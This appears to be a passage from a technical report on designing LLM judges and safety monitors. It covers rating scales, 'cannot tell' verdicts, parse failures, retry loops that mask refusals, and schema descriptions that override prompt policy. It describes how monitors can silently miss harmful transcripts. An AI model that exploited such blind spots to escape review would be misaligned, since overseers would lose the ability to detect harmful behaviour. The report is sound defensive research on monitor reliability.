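Changing the scale can also change the scores. In tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the choice of scale alone shifted average ratings by up to 0.93 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate how toxic sentences were, perhaps because they treated zero as neutral instead of as the midpoint. A threshold chosen for one scale may therefore let too much or too little through on another.

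A judge's underlying assessment may be more stable than its score. In five open-weight models, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces judgments to shared internal components and finds that separate components then convert them into a particular format. The inconsistency between formats arises mainly in this conversion.

Human agreement isn't a fixed standard either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that many items have more than one defensible rating, and that the way researchers collect ratings can change which judge they select.

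### Verdicts for missing or conflicting evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models chose "refuted" rather than "conflicting", with an average confidence of 96%.

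The models chose a side much less often when the instructions were more detailed. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models chose a side 59% to 64% of the time when the prompt only listed the four labels. The range fell to 21% to 48% when the prompt also included guidance on when to use "conflicting" and three worked examples. In an earlier setup without a "conflicting" option, the rate was above 84%.

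Some of the remaining errors fit this report's narrow definition of dishonesty. In a fresh conversation, two judges recognized that the evidence was two-sided in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. Xu did not independently confirm the dataset's labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable verdicts.

The panel also had trouble with missing evidence. Of 35 claims that lacked enough evidence, it labeled 24 correctly, called five conflicting and chose a side on the other six.

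### An invented example with 10,000 transcripts

The following numbers are invented. A monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, and 500 of them lack the evidence needed for a verdict, perhaps because the log of an important tool call is missing. Of those 500, 20 involve harmful behavior. Suppose the monitor makes no mistakes on the other 9,500 and answers "not harmful" whenever it has to decide without that evidence.

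When the monitor chooses a third value, "cannot tell", the transcript goes to a person who can find the missing log. The monitor chooses this value on 60% of the 500 transcripts, whether or not they are harmful.

| Design | Human reviews for missing evidence | Harmful cases found | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced yes/no | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| "Cannot tell" used 60% of the time | 300 | 12 | 8 |
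| Code detects every missing log | 500 | 20 | 0 |

With the third value, reviewers read 25 transcripts for each harmful case they find. If they instead read 300 transcripts chosen at random from all 10,000, they would find fewer than one of the 20 harmful cases on average. The method in the last row requires no judgment from the model, but it works only if code can detect that a log is missing.

The result depends on how selectively the monitor answers "cannot tell". If it gives that answer on only 30% of the harmful cases, reviewers find six instead of 12. If it also gives that answer on 5% of the complete transcripts, it adds 475 reviews. It would add almost 3,300 at the 34.5% rate that Ling and colleagues found on difficult but answerable logic problems.

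### Parse failures, refusals and retries

Parse failure rates can differ greatly between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's written verdicts did not parse, compared with almost none of another's. If a program dropped these replies, it would compare the two judges on different cases. The researchers switched to an enforced schema that puts the explanation before the verdict, and they stop the experiment if parse errors remain above a set limit after a rerun.

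A strict parser also rejects usable verdicts if the reply contains anything besides JSON. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned the JSON alone.

Developers often respond to a parse failure by asking the model again. Verma (2026) studied this retry loop in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, using nine models that answered questions in three steps. The prompt gave the schema, but nothing enforced it. When an output failed validation, the software sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

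The loop hid most of the failures. Of 3,997 attempts, 28% failed, but 97% of the runs eventually finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. Without Haiku, the failure rate was 9%.

Haiku put code-block marks around its JSON on every first attempt. Removing them would have fixed only 45% of the resulting parsing failures. Most of the others also exceeded a length limit, but the error message mentioned only the parsing problem. In all 24 steps where Haiku ran out of attempts, its final text was too long. A length limit on a judge's explanation could cause the same failure even when the verdict is usable.

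Verma did not check whether the answers were right, so the study can't show whether retries make verdicts worse. They could do so if the model had a good reason not to fill in the form. Suppose a judge replies in prose that it lacks evidence 80% of the time, and the software allows four independent attempts. The chance of getting at least one parseable verdict is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The program would then record a verdict in most cases, with no sign that the judge had usually declined. In Usman's *PhantomFill* tests, Haiku's honest refusals to fill in required fields would have triggered this kind of loop.

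Xu avoided the problem by retrying only after network or server errors, never after an unreadable or unwanted verdict. Of 1,140 requests, 21 needed a retry, and all 21 then succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 gave two replies without a usable verdict, one of them a refusal with no text. Xu kept both in the totals.

Refusals could be especially important to a monitor, because the most harmful transcripts may also be the most likely to make the model refuse. If the software drops refusals as parse failures, it may lose the cases it was built to find. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of structured outputs describes a `refusal` field for safety refusals, and Anthropic's service marks them by giving "refusal" as the reason the output stopped. Code can check for these signals before parsing the reply.

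Safety tests that force a model to answer with a letter rarely register refusals, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models. The scores therefore don't measure willingness to refuse.

### Schema descriptions that act as instructions

A schema can include a description of each field. The model receives these descriptions as input, although developers often treat them as documentation. Lin cites an example from OpenAI in which the description of a content-moderation field is "Type of violation, if the content is violating guidelines. Null otherwise." This description is part of the moderation policy because it specifies when the model should report a violation.

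Lin tested how much weight models give to this text by putting the correct category definitions in the prompt and assigning them to the wrong categories in the schema. The table shows percent accuracy for models without hidden reasoning.

| Model | Correct definitions in the prompt only | Wrong definitions added in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 73.3 |
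| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 93.8 |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, so Haiku must often have followed the schema instead of the prompt. Medium reasoning effort did little to protect GPT-5.5, whose accuracy still fell from 100% to 75.8%.

A monitor could have the same problem if developers updated its policy in the prompt but left an old definition in the schema. Someone who reviewed only the prompt would not notice the mismatch. The effect might be smaller than in Lin's tests, because an outdated definition would usually conflict less sharply with the prompt than Lin's swapped definitions did. Lin recommends keeping one master copy of each definition and estimates that fewer than 100 requests are enough to check which text a model follows.

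### Evidence and costs of the main safeguards

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning before the verdict | Direct tests on judges, with mixed results | More tokens, and sometimes a second call |
| An escape value in every closed-choice field | Direct tests in fact-checking and form filling, with uneven benefits | Human reviews and unnecessary abstentions |
| A separate channel for refusals | Inferred from how the services handle refusals | An extra check in the code |
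| Keeping the judge's raw reply | Direct evidence that it helps locate errors | Storage and protection of private data |
| Reporting parse failures as results | Direct evidence that rates differ; the benefit to decisions is inferred | One more category to count |
| Testing on unanswerable cases | Direct evidence that it reveals unsupported verdicts | Preparing the test cases |

The evidence for letting a model reason freely, including methods that use a second call to format the answer, is strongest on math. None of the judge experiments described here compares reasoning in unrestricted prose with the same reasoning inside a JSON field. A developer would have to run that comparison on the monitor's own task to know whether the second call is worth paying for.

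Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, show why it helps to keep the raw reply. Their judge checked a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Code then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final label would have thought that the judge had abstained or the search had failed.

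In one configuration, 34 claims that were clearly true or false ended up labeled "not enough information", though the judge had received complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge abstained on 15, and the code replaced its verdict on the other 18. On one dataset, these replacements lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues counted malformed replies separately from abstentions, which kept technical failures from being mistaken for caution.

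*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports parse results well. The researchers reparsed all 486,620 replies from their judge and found valid JSON in at least 99.99% of them for each type of question. Readers can therefore rule out parse failures as a major source of error in those scores, which they could not do from the accuracy alone.

A high parse rate doesn't show whether the judge had enough evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges on 300 claims after replacing the evidence for each with evidence about another claim. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and 63% of those verdicts matched the correct label. A judge with 27 billion parameters gave a definite verdict on 21, and 81% of those matched. Both models may have drawn on information about the claims from their training.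 An ordinary accuracy test would have counted the matching verdicts as correct. A developer who wants verdicts based only on the transcript should count every definite verdict on such cases as an error, even when it matches the label.
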